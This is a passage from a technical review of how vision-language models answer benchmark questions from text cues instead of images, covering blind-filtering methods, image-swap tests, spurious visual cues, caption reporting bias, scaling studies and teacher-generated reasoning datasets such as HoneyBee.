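Asadi and colleagues' own filter, B-Clean, leaves the images out without mentioning it. Each model in a comparison answers the whole benchmark this way. B-Clean then removes every question that at least one of them got right, and all the models answer the remaining questions with images. An optional extra step trains a text-only model on the removed questions and any available training set, and removes whatever that model can answer as well. The published results, which omit this step, are as follows:

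| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark, but lucky guesses account for much of this. Asadi and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro as having four options per question. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be correct on 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%, of such questions. With five options, as in the other two benchmarks, the figure is 49%. B-Clean would therefore discard about half of a benchmark even if none of its questions could be answered without the image. Running each model several times and removing only the questions it consistently answers correctly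 would discard fewer questions unnecessarily.

The most striking results are for MicroVQA, where accuracy on the remaining questions is close to the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the original questions correctly with images, and only about 37 of those remained after filtering. The models may have relied on the text for most of their correct answers. But the filter also tends to keep difficult questions and those with a wrong answer key, which would lower accuracy even for a model that used every image.

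Asadi and colleagues stress that the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases the second and third models swapped places, but after cleaning they were only one or two points apart on about 500 questions, a gap that chance could easily produce. The researchers also warn that the new scores are meaningful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

### Training a text-only model on the questions

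The text-only radiology model that beat the frontier systems and the radiologists was a test for patterns that a model has to learn from many examples. Training it took only three passes over its training questions on a single desktop machine.

Many benchmarks, however, have no training set. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, therefore split the test questions into five parts. They train Qwen2-7B, a text-only model, on the questions, options and answers in four parts, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so every question gets a score from a model that did not train on it. For a benchmark of 5,130 questions, this takes about 36 minutes on one GPU.

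The gain from this training helps distinguish shortcuts based on patterns in a benchmark's answers from those based on knowledge learned in pre-training. On VSI-Bench, which uses templates to generate questions about indoor videos, the blind score rose from 24.7% to 42.7%. One pattern a model could learn is that more than half of the benchmark's counting questions have the answer "2". On MMMU, a collection of college-level questions, the blind score barely changed, from 34.2% to 33.6%. Yet GPT-4o can answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image, so it must rely mostly on what it learned in pre-training. Rebalancing the answers would help with VSI-Bench but do little for MMMU.

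The method also reveals differences between benchmarks that an ordinary blind test misses. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, both close to chance. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

Models trained on data from the same generator also learn these patterns. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions about other scenes, made with VSI-Bench's templates. The model's score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. A developer who looked only at the score with video might have credited the whole gain to better spatial understanding.

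To repair the benchmark, the team used hand-written filters to remove 54% of the questions, mainly those with predictable answers. The fine-tuned model's score fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with it. The gap between the two scores widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it unchanged on average. B-Clean's results don't include a comparison with random removal.

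A small gain from training does not prove that a dataset is clean, because a stronger model might find more shortcuts. Related questions can also inflate the gain if they fall into different parts of the dataset, although keeping all the questions about each scene together lowered it only from 17.9 to 17.0 points on VSI-Bench. A text-only model also cannot detect cues in the images or in the combination of text and image.

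### Changing the image

A developer has to change the images a model receives to learn whether the model uses them. Gu and colleagues chose 40 medical questions and replaced each picture with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5 scored 83.3% with the original pictures and 51.7% with the replacements, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. Some replacements may have been harder to read than the originals, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, so the drop does not measure only reliance on the text.

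Ye and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using pairs of computer-drawn coordinate plots. The two plots in a pair differ in one fact, such as the position of a named point, and the same question has a different correct answer for each. A model must answer both correctly to earn credit. If it ignores the picture and always gives its most likely response, it will give the same answer to both and score zero, so there is no chance level to subtract. Without images, Gemma-3 kept 73% of its accuracy on ordinary open-ended questions from a public training set but scored zero on these pairs.

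Photographs and scans are harder to alter in this way. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) describes a test that erases the lesion and keeps the question the same. Many earlier tests instead kept the image and asked about a finding that was not there. A correct "no" may then come from the wording of the question, so it does not show that the model examined the scan.

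A developer can also use the wrong-image test on individual questions. *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026) scores answers to 2,000 medical questions, each asked with the correct image, with no image and with an image from another question. An answer that is right only with the correct image is good evidence that the image mattered. In one example, reinforcement learning corrected a model's answer about an abdominal scan, but the model had already been giving the correct answer when it was shown no scan or the wrong one. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would count this as an improvement in reading scans.

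Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, used a blank image, a wrong image of the same type and a wrong image of another type. Across ten base models, 45 to 88% of the responses to these inputs treated them as valid. They trace the behaviour to the training loss. The lowest loss that a model can reach without images exceeds the lowest loss with them by exactly

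I(A; V | Q),

the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. If the wording almost determines the answer, this quantity is close to zero, and the loss hardly distinguishes a model that reads the image from one that ignores it. Ordinary training sets also contain no mismatched images, so nothing in training discourages a confident answer to one.

The team added such images to the training data, with responses that decline to answer. This lowered the rate to between 3% and 18%, and most of the remaining errors were on wrong images of the same type. But the models then sometimes declined to answer when the image was correct. Across four runs, one model declined 3.5% to 25% of valid questions. Such training also makes the simplest blind test less informative. A model that has learned to decline whenever the image is blank will score very low on this test,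 but it may still answer from the wording when it has a suitable image.

### Probing internal activations

All these tests infer what a model does from its answers. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) instead looked inside the model for signs that it was answering without using the image it had been given. They used probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of a response from the model's internal activations. Training a probe required examples of answers that did and did not depend on the image. Nobody can observe this dependence directly, so the team labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said, without the image, that it could not answer.

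The probe might only have learned to recognise certain topics. To control for this, the team had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times and looked for pairs where two phrasings of the same question about the same image received different labels. On these pairs, linear probes were right 57 to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the responses was right 45 to 67% of the time.

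Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the image did much better, reaching 97% in one case. However, the labels already depend on how much the response changes when the image is removed, and the activations cover the response itself. The probes may therefore have detected little more than the model refusing to answer without the image.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that blind answering has two forms. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answers from that. They support this with a measure of how much the question raises the probability of the correct answer compared with a bare prompt:

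log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?").

For the Ovis2.5-2B model, this measure averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The wording of the radiology questions therefore didn't help the model on average, yet the model still gave the same answer to many of them with and without the image. If the proposal is correct, rewriting questions would address only one of the two forms. But the evidence is correlational, and the labels have a basic weakness: a model may give the same answer with and without an image because the image confirmed what the text suggested. The team presents the two forms as a hypothesis, to be tested by altering the activations and checking whether the answers change.

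### Testing for cues in the picture

Visual cues need separate tests. Yang and colleagues ran 15 models on SpuriVerse, their collection of 124 misleading visual patterns. All scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing on the original questions, and the best scored 37.9%. These questions came from GPT-4o's errors, so low scores were likely, at least for GPT-4o. The models scored between 23% and 51% on generated images with the misleading feature, compared with between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

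Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16% to only 25%, while warning it about misleading features raised its accuracy to 42%. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. After training on generated images for some of the patterns, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 35.2% to 78.4% on patterns it had not seen, though there were only about 25 of these. Yang and colleagues conclude that models can learn to look past misleading features in general. However, performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%. Every training image contained a misleading feature, so the model may partly have learned to avoid the answer that the most obvious feature suggests, which would be a new shortcut.

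*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for visual cues in ordinary photographs. For each type of object, GPT-4 proposes things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks the photographs by how clearly each cue appears. Finally, the method tests whether the vision-language model detects the object in the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs, and the difference in its answers between the two groups measures how much it relies on the cue.

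GPT-4o-mini recognised objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, 88.0% of the time when the strongest cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. When the object itself was absent, the cue raised the rate of false sightings from 1.4% to 11.2%. Qwen3.5-9B, released in 2026, showed the same pattern, with recognition falling from 96.9% to 86.4% without the cue and false sightings rising from 0.3% to 6.8% with it. These differences are probably somewhat larger than the cue's true effect, because the method reports the cue with the largest difference for each object, and photographs without the usual surroundings may also be harder in other ways, such as showing the object smaller.

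Five changes to the prompt, including one that named the strongest cue, did not remove the effect. Hosseini and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the output of a vision encoder alone and found a difference in recognition of about 6 points, similar to the full Qwen2-VL model's on the same photographs. At least part of the bias therefore arises before the language model processes the picture, and cleaner question text cannot correct that part.

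## Scaling up captions and other text scraped from the web

Hosseini and colleagues traced part of the bias to the vision encoder. Encoders such as CLIP learn from pictures and captions that developers collect from the web, often by the billion. The captions are weak labels because people didn't write them to train models, and a larger collection may only repeat what people usually write.

### What captions leave out

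People who describe a picture tend to omit whatever is obvious or irrelevant. This reporting bias makes some information rare in captions even when it is plainly visible in the pictures. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue that it particularly affects reasoning about spatial relations, counting, negation and the order of events. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which speakers give relevant information and no more than is needed. Someone with a photo of two pets writes "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" would suggest that the order matters. For the same reason, people don't usually mention that the photo contains no parrots, or that a ball in mid-air will come down.

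To test this prediction, the team searched the training text of three families of models. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, learned from LAION-2B, a web collection of about two billion image-text pairs. LLaVA-1.5 learned partly from text that GPT-4 wrote, and Molmo partly from PixMo, whose captions come from paid annotators. The team also searched COCO, whose captions come from crowd workers. They looked for keywords such as "left of", "two", "not" and "before", then read 100 matches of each kind to estimate how many described something in the picture, since a phrase like "Jeans under $25" contains a keyword but doesn't describe a spatial relation.

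| Training text | Spatial relations | Counts | Negations | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. The spatial search covered only four phrases and left out words such as "behind", so the true shares are probably higher. Even 0.1% of two billion is about two million captions, but Kamath and colleagues argue that these concepts are harder to learn than colours. Black looks much the same on shoes as on a horse, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" describe scenes with little in common.

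CLIP's training method also lets the model ignore a phrase like "left of", even when the caption includes it. The model only has to match each picture with its own caption among the others in a batch, and the words "cat" and "dog" are usually enough for that.

### Larger models and larger datasets

Kamath and colleagues then tested the four skills, using 200 to 800 pictures for each skill. In most tests, the model had to choose the right caption, such as "a mug under a table" instead of "a mug on a table". The scores below are percentages.

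| Model | Spatial | Negation | Counting | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 11.1 | 50.0 |
| OpenCLIP, smallest (ViT-B/32) | 30.6 | 11.5 | 43.4 | 58.5 |
| OpenCLIP, largest (ViT-g/14) | 28.4 | 12.7 | 59.0 | 52.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 37.6 | 33.4 | 47.3 | 72.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 61.7 | 28.4 | 48.9 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 41.3 | 83.8 | 80.5 |
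| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 64.7 | 88.2 | 97.0 |

People scored 100% on all four tests. OpenCLIP did worse than guessing on negation because it ignored the word "not". Three of the four captions negated something visible, such as "not red" for a red car, so ignoring "not" led the model to match the picture with a wrong caption.

To see how scale affects performance, the team fitted curves to 32 OpenCLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion image-text pairs. The models processed between 3 and 34 billion examples during training. Errors on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, fell steeply as computing power increased, but errors on the spatial and order-of-events tests did not fall at all. Negation improved very slightly, with the error rate still around 87%. Counting, the skill that appears most often in LAION captions, also improved, but matching people at that rate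 would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

Captions from other languages did not supply the missing information either. A ViT-B/32 model whose training data included translated captions scored lower than the English-only version on three of the tests, including counting, where the score fell from 43.4% to 23.3%. It scored 4 points higher on negation. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages omit the same things, but a single small model is weak evidence for that.

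They acknowledge that scaling laws are hypotheses and that these trends could break at much larger scales. Their own results include a sign of this. LLaVA-1.5 gained 24 points on spatial relations when its language model grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the flat curve for OpenCLIP does not apply to every kind of vision-language model. The high scores of o1 are harder to interpret because OpenAI has not published its training data.

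### Asking annotators for the missing information

If people omit counts and positions because nobody has asked for them, they should include them when asked. Kamath and colleagues gave annotators the same 100 COCO pictures with one of four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets, and the fourth asked explicitly for all four kinds of information. The table gives the percentage of captions that contained each kind.

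| Kind of information | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | Instructions written for the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counts | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negations | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Order of events | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions mention counts and positions, and the resulting captions included more of both, but no more references to the order of events. When the team kept the COCO instructions but required at least 50 words, mentions of spatial relations and counts roughly doubled, but none of the 50 captions contained negations or described the order of events.

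A developer could give such instructions to a model instead of to people, but they don't ensure that the model describes positions correctly. LLaVA's developers instructed GPT-4 in this way, and the resulting text mentioned counts and positions more often than COCO's captions did. Many of the mentions were wrong, such as "left of" for an object on the right. After the team discarded these and other false matches, the share of LLaVA text with counts fell from 12.4% to 6.0%.

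The team could not afford to build a large training set with their instructions, so they tested the idea on a small scale by fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 examples. Of these, 39% involved counting, the same share as in the captions written to their instructions. Accuracy on the counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same number of ordinary LLaVA examples. With 507 test pictures, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the advantage is modest and somewhat uncertain. The added examples were questions with answers, so it remains untested whether captions containing counts would help as much in pre-training.

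### Misleading cues in 194 models

Captions can also mislead through what they contain, as when cows appear almost only in captions about the countryside. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) examined how such cues affect 194 public CLIP-type models. The models come from 16 families and have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Their 24 training datasets contain between 13 million and 12.8 billion image-text pairs. None of the models received further training for the tests. Each model compared a picture with phrases such as "a photo of a pickup car" and chose the closest phrase.

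Average accuracy can hide reliance on a cue, so the main measure is worst-group accuracy. The researchers divide the test pictures into groups, one for each combination of correct answer and cue, and take the lowest score:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct answers in g / pictures in g).

Suppose a model is right on 95% of 900 ordinary pictures and on 30% of 100 pictures with a misleading background. Its average accuracy is 88.5%, but its worst-group accuracy is 30%.

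Sarridis and colleagues used two tests of this kind. In CelebA, the model decides whether a celebrity's hair is blonde, and the cue is gender, because most blonde celebrities in the dataset are women. Hair color and gender together give four groups. In UrbanCars, each picture combines a city or country car with two cues, a city or country background and an object such as a traffic light or a cow, which gives eight groups. The table shows rank correlations across the models, where 1 means that a larger value always goes with a better score and 0 means no relationship.

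| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of visual tokens | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Scaling laws predict that larger models trained on more data will perform better. The relationship between model size and performance weakens with one cue and disappears with two. Results on the UrbanCars pictures suggest that this is because larger models became better at using the context, which helps only when the context is right. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both cues agreed with the car and 0.16 when both conflicted with it, while the correlation between dataset size and accuracy was about the same in both cases (0.53 and 0.54).

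Model size may still matter on UrbanCars, despite the correlation of zero. When the researchers repeated the test with 80 differently worded prompts, the correlation rose to 0.19, which is weak but unlikely to be chance with 194 models. They also compared 26 pairs of models that differed only in size. On average, the larger model gained 2.6 points on ImageNet and lost 4.2 on UrbanCars. These pairs come from only 11 series of models, and the effect evidently depends on more than size. Between the smallest and largest model, all five series trained on Google's WebLI dataset lost between 5 and 32 points, while the four trained on LAION-2B, CommonCrawl or DataComp gained up to 8 points or stayed level.

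### More data or better-chosen data

Sarridis and colleagues conclude that the size and curation of the training data predict robustness more reliably than any other design choice. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, which a filtering network had selected, averaged 78.7% accuracy in the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The researchers attribute the gap to curation alone.

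Other comparisons in the same results do not support so large an effect. The filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B, which come from the same source, tied at 62.0%. DFN-2B, another filtered dataset, scored 62.8%, and the loosely filtered LAION-2B scored 62.2%. These averages also mix models with different architectures, and some of the DFNDR-2B models' advantage probably comes from the training method of MobileCLIP2, the model family most closely associated with that dataset. Filtering did have a large effect on CelebA, where DataComp-1B scored 81.1% and CommonPool-1B scored 52.7%.

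The benefit of size is also uneven. In the CommonPool series, the worst-group score on UrbanCars rose from 21.2% with 13 million pairs to 62.0% with a billion, but was 60.8% with 12.8 billion. Going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B added 2 points. Much of the overall correlation may therefore come from the smallest datasets, because models trained on them recognise little of anything. On CelebA, however, the largest CommonPool dataset raised the score further, from 52.7% to 82.1%.

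This helps to reconcile the two studies, which seem to disagree about data. Kamath and colleagues enlarged one source, so the share of captions with spatial relations presumably stayed about the same. Sarridis and colleagues calculated correlations across datasets that differ in origin and filtering as well as size. The two studies also examine different problems. Captions often name the car in the picture, and a larger collection contains more pickups photographed in cities, from which a model can learn to recognise the vehicle in any setting. But a model cannot learn positions from captions that omit them, however many there are. If a cue accompanies the label at a fixed rate, enlarging the dataset does not change that rate, as the arithmetic for generated questions showed. Both studies give more reason to change what the data contain than to add parameters.

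Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) reached a different result on model size in an earlier study, *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal against common and uncommon backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. Among models trained on LAION-2B, a small model lost 20.0 points of accuracy on the uncommon backgrounds, while the largest lost 10.6. More data from the same source barely reduced the loss, but filtered data did reduce it. However, *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the loss on these photographs to viewpoint, the animal's size in the frame and confusion between similar species. The larger models may therefore have been better at telling species apart without being better at disregarding backgrounds.

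Developers usually choose filters that raise average accuracy, but these filters may also strengthen social biases. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly 131 CLIP models associate social groups with pleasant or unpleasant things. The training dataset predicted these associations better than architecture did, and models trained on datasets filtered for performance tended to have stronger ones. A filter that keeps image-caption pairs because the caption fits the image well may also keep stereotyped pairs.

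### From encoders to models that write out their reasoning

None of the models in the study of 194 can write a chain of thought, and the scaling curves for counting and spatial relations also cover only CLIP-type models. A vision-language model may use the same encoder differently. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) found that text-generating models built on CLIP's encoder did better than CLIP itself, most of all on spatial relations, where CLIP was close to chance. The encoder had therefore captured information about position that CLIP did not use when matching pictures with captions.

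Results on misleading cues carry over only in part. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked models to reason about whether a bird was a land bird or a water bird. When the background conflicted with the bird, Qwen2.5-VL scored 34% with 3 billion parameters, 64% with 7 billion and 75% with 72 billion. All three scored at least 93% when the background agreed. Larger models did better on this task, but on CelebA the largest Qwen model scored 82% when gender conflicted with hair colour, compared with 88% for the smaller two. Training a model to write out its reasoning did not by itself protect it from misleading cues. LLaVA-CoT scored 36% on the conflicting birds, while Llama 3.2 11B, the model it was built from, scored 49%.

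Increasing model size helped less when the cues were more varied. Yang and colleagues tested models on generated SpuriVerse images that contain a misleading feature. Qwen2.5-VL scored 42.8% with 7 billion parameters and 42.4% with 32 billion. Llama 3.2 scored 42.6% with 11 billion parameters and 38.1% with 90 billion, although the larger version did 5 points better on ordinary questions. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did best, at 50.0% and 51.5%, but both scored more than 30 points lower than on ordinary questions.

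These comparisons vary the size of the model but not the amount of web data. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied both, training text-generating models from scratch on web pages, books and image-text documents. They trained each model twice on the same text, once with the images and once with blank placeholders. Without images, the loss on text that accompanied images was 3.4% higher at the smallest computing budget and 8.1% higher at the largest. On the fitted curve, a tenfold increase in the budget multiplies this gap by about 1.8. Models trained with larger budgets thus made more use of the images, which counts against the idea that scale necessarily strengthens reliance on text.

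The loss averages over all the words, however, so the widening gap could come mostly from naming objects. Wu and colleagues also gave the models spatial problems described entirely in words. Scores rose with model size and training data whether or not the model had received images, perhaps because books and web pages contain spatial language that captions lack. In the largest model, the advantage from images was most lasting in locating objects, navigation and planning, and less consistent in spatial relations and geometry. The experiment did not test whether a model reasons from the picture when the wording suggests a different answer.

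## Scaling up and filtering reasoning written by a model

Captions rarely explain how to solve a problem, so developers who want chains of thought about pictures usually have a stronger model, the teacher, write them and then train a smaller model, the student, to reproduce them. *HoneyBee* (Bansal, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that this works, and that it works better with more data. The team compared many ways of building such a dataset while keeping the teacher, the students and the tests the same, then combined the choices that helped into a dataset of 2.5 million examples.

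### How HoneyBee was built

The teacher was Llama-4-Scout, an open model with 109 billion parameters. The students were Perception Language Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Bansal and colleagues chose them because these models could not yet write chains of thought about images. Using such students makes the effect of the data easy to see, but some of the improvement must come from learning to write out reasoning at all.

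The team first had the teacher solve questions from six existing datasets and trained the 3B and 8B students on each set of solutions. ViRL, a cleaned collection of about 39,000 visual questions with known answers, gave the highest average accuracy across five benchmarks, at 40.1%. The weakest dataset gave 36.0%, and mixing ViRL with the others gave between 38.2% and 38.6%.

They then enlarged ViRL in two ways. The teacher wrote 16 chains for each real question, and the team kept the roughly 400,000 chains that reached the known answer. The teacher also wrote 14 new questions for each image. These questions had no known answers, so the teacher solved each one four times, and any answer that appeared at least three times became the label. The chains that agreed with these labels added about a million examples. Finally, the team put a teacher-written caption of the image in front of each solution.

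The visual part of the dataset has 1.44 million examples but only about 28,000 different images, so each image appears about 51 times on average. The other 1.04 million examples are text-only reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics.

Filtering 16 chains per question against the answer gives more weight to questions the teacher usually gets right. If the teacher is right nine times in ten, about 14 of the 16 chains are kept. If it can only guess among four options, about four are kept, all of which reach the right answer by luck.

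### Gains from more images, questions and chains

Bansal and colleagues compared three ways of enlarging a dataset. They started with an eighth of ViRL and made it two, four and eight times larger by adding images, generated questions about the same images, or reasoning chains for the same questions. All three raised average accuracy for both the 3B and 8B students. For example, accuracy was 37.6% with a random half of the data and 40.1% with the full set. With the finished dataset, accuracy kept rising from 50,000 examples to 250,000 and then to 2.5 million, with no sign of levelling off.

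Larger datasets also meant more training, however, because every run made five passes over its data. With batches of 2,048 examples, the 3B student would have received about 95 updates on all of ViRL and about 12 on an eighth of it. The extra updates probably account for part of the gain.

In *OpenMMReasoner*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained each model until it stopped improving, which makes their comparison less dependent on training time. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which averaged 45.3% on three mathematics benchmarks. They sampled solutions to the same questions from the teacher for one, two, four or eight rounds and kept only the verified ones. The average rose to 50.5%, 52.7%, 52.9% and 55.2% respectively. Training on several solutions to each question therefore seems to help more than training on one.

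The full HoneyBee dataset improved students of all three sizes:

| Student | Average of ten benchmarks | MathVerse, vision-only | DynaMath | HallusionBench | MATH500 (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25.9% → 36.2% | 17.8% → 29.4% | 30.3% → 39.3% | 50.3% → 56.1% | 15.2% → 36.8% |
| 3B | 33.8% → 46.2% | 18.0% → 42.8% | 37.0% → 51.9% | 61.1% → 65.0% | 30.4% → 59.4% |
| 8B | 34.6% → 49.8% | 19.3% → 43.0% | 36.7% → 53.3% | 64.0% → 68.8% | 34.0% → 63.6% |

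### Whether the gains could be shortcuts

The vision-only version of MathVerse prints the whole question inside the picture, so the 3B student's gain of 24.8 points cannot come from the wording of the text prompt. It could still come from the words in the picture, because a model that has learned to read the printed question may be able to solve it without using the diagram.

The same student gained 29 points on MATH500, which has no pictures, so much of its gain on MathVerse may come from getting better at mathematics. The team also used MathVerse, along with four other benchmarks, to choose the recipe and the best checkpoint of each run, which probably inflates the MathVerse score a little. But the student's score on DynaMath, which played no part in these choices, rose by 14.9 points, so selection does not explain all of the improvement.

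HallusionBench tests more directly whether a model relies on what it expects to see. It asks yes-or-no questions, some about pictures edited so that the usual answer is wrong. The 3B student improved by 3.9 points, which raised its lead over chance (about 50%) from 11 to 15 points. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model of the same size without this training, scored higher on HallusionBench (66.0%) but much lower on MathVerse (35.0%). HoneyBee seems to have improved problem-solving far more than resistance to misleading expectations, though there is no sign that it reduced that resistance.

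Bansal and colleagues report no scores with the images withheld, and neither benchmark can replace such a blind test. Blind scores can change how a gain is interpreted, as they did for the model that Brown and colleagues trained on template questions. That model gained almost as much without the video as with it.

### Changes that helped and changes that hurt

Before building the full dataset, the team tried nine changes to the ViRL data. The table shows the average accuracy of the 3B and 8B students on the five benchmarks.

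| Change to the data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.1% |
| Add text-only reasoning problems | 43.1% |
| Put a caption before each solution | 41.4% |
| Print the question inside the image, for half the data | 38.8% |
| Rotate images or combine them with others, for half the data | 38.5% |
| Remove questions the teacher answers without the image | 36.5% |
| Remove the shorter half of the chains | 36.4% |
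| Remove questions the teacher answers from a caption | 35.6% |
| Give questions ten answer options, for half the data | 34.6% |
| Balance the levels of difficulty | 34.6% |

Only two changes helped, and both added text. Adding text-only problems raised the MathVerse average from 33.7% to 39.7%, although it also made the dataset larger, so the comparison is not at equal size. Training on the visual chains alone raised MATH500 from 32.2% to 39.2%, so learning also carried over from visual problems to text. These visual benchmarks evidently depend heavily on reasoning that a model can learn from text. Such reasoning is not a shortcut as long as the model still takes its starting facts from the picture, but it makes a higher average weak evidence that the model reads images better.

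Captions raised the MathVerse average by 3.3 points and lowered the MathVista average by 1.7. Their value also depended on how the teacher produced them. The 41.4% came from captions and solutions that the teacher wrote separately. The result was 40.0% when the teacher wrote both in one response, and 37.8% when it received its own caption before solving the problem. In the last case, the teacher may have relied on the caption and repeated its mistakes, but the team did not test this. *MMFineReason* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that captions added almost nothing when the chains were already long and detailed.

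### Removing questions the teacher can answer blind

The drop from 40.1% to 36.5% seems to suggest that developers should keep questions that a model can answer without the image. The compared datasets were not the same size, however. The blind filter removed 42% of the examples, and the caption filter removed 55%. The random half of the data is therefore a fairer comparison:

| Training data | Share kept | 3B student | 8B student | Average on MathVerse |
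|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 38.8% | 41.3% | 33.7% |
| Random half | 50% | 35.1% | 40.0% | 30.6% |
| Not answerable blind | 58% | 36.0% | 36.9% | 32.0% |
| Not answerable from a caption | 45% | 34.7% | 36.5% | 29.3% |

If each doubling of the data adds 2.5 points, training on a random 58% of the data would have given a score of about 38.1%, and a random 45% about 37.2%. On this rough estimate, the smaller dataset explains 2.0 of the 3.6 points lost to the blind filter and 2.9 of the 4.5 lost to the caption filter. Almost all of the remaining 1.6 points or so in each case comes from the 8B student. The 3B student did slightly better on the blind-filtered data than on the random half, and the average MathVerse score was also slightly higher. With a single run for each student, some of these differences may be noise.

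The rest of the loss may be real, because the filter removes different kinds of questions. One of Bansal and colleagues' examples gives a right triangle with a hypotenuse of 10 and asks for the distance from the right angle to the hypotenuse's midpoint. The text contains everything needed, and a model can learn sound geometry from a chain that uses the theorem about the median. Another question asks what would increase the deer population in a food web, with "decrease in lion" among the options. The model can take a shortcut here by ignoring the diagram and relying on general knowledge. A filter based only on whether the teacher answers correctly removes both questions, along with any the teacher happened to guess correctly.

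Filters that preserve the mix of topics have given better results. Dong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VisNec*, score each example by how much the image helps a model predict the given response:

score = loss without the image − loss with the image.

They sort the questions into 20 groups by topic, discard every example with a score of zero or less, and keep the highest-scoring ones in each group. Training on 15% of LLaVA-665K, a general collection of visual questions and instructions, matched training on all of it. On the smaller Vision-Flan dataset, training on 15% of the data gave a relative improvement of 15.8% over training on all of it. *Does the Question Really Matter?* (2026) uses a different measure of whether an example needs both the question and the image, and reports a gain of 4.8% from training on 15% of Vision-Flan.

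These results are compatible with HoneyBee's, because most of the examples involved have short answers rather than long solutions, and most of the tests measure general visual skills rather than mathematics. The surgical questions from Perez and colleagues were also about what a video shows, and filtering them improved results too. Removing text-answerable items seems to help most when the skill to be learned is visual.

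A negative VisNec score can also reveal a wrong label. In one example, the recorded answer to "Is it outdoors?" is "Yes", but the picture shows a room. However, filtering by this score could also discard valuable examples. If a model associates dogs with four legs, a picture of a three-legged dog may lower the probability it assigns to the correct answer "three", and the filter would treat a correct label as an error.

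### Labels chosen by majority vote

The million HoneyBee examples with generated questions depend on answers that nobody had checked. As with any majority vote, requiring three matching answers out of four removes occasional mistakes much better than shared ones. If a particular wrong answer appears in each chain with probability q, independently of the other chains, it becomes the label with probability

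4q³(1 − q) + q⁴.

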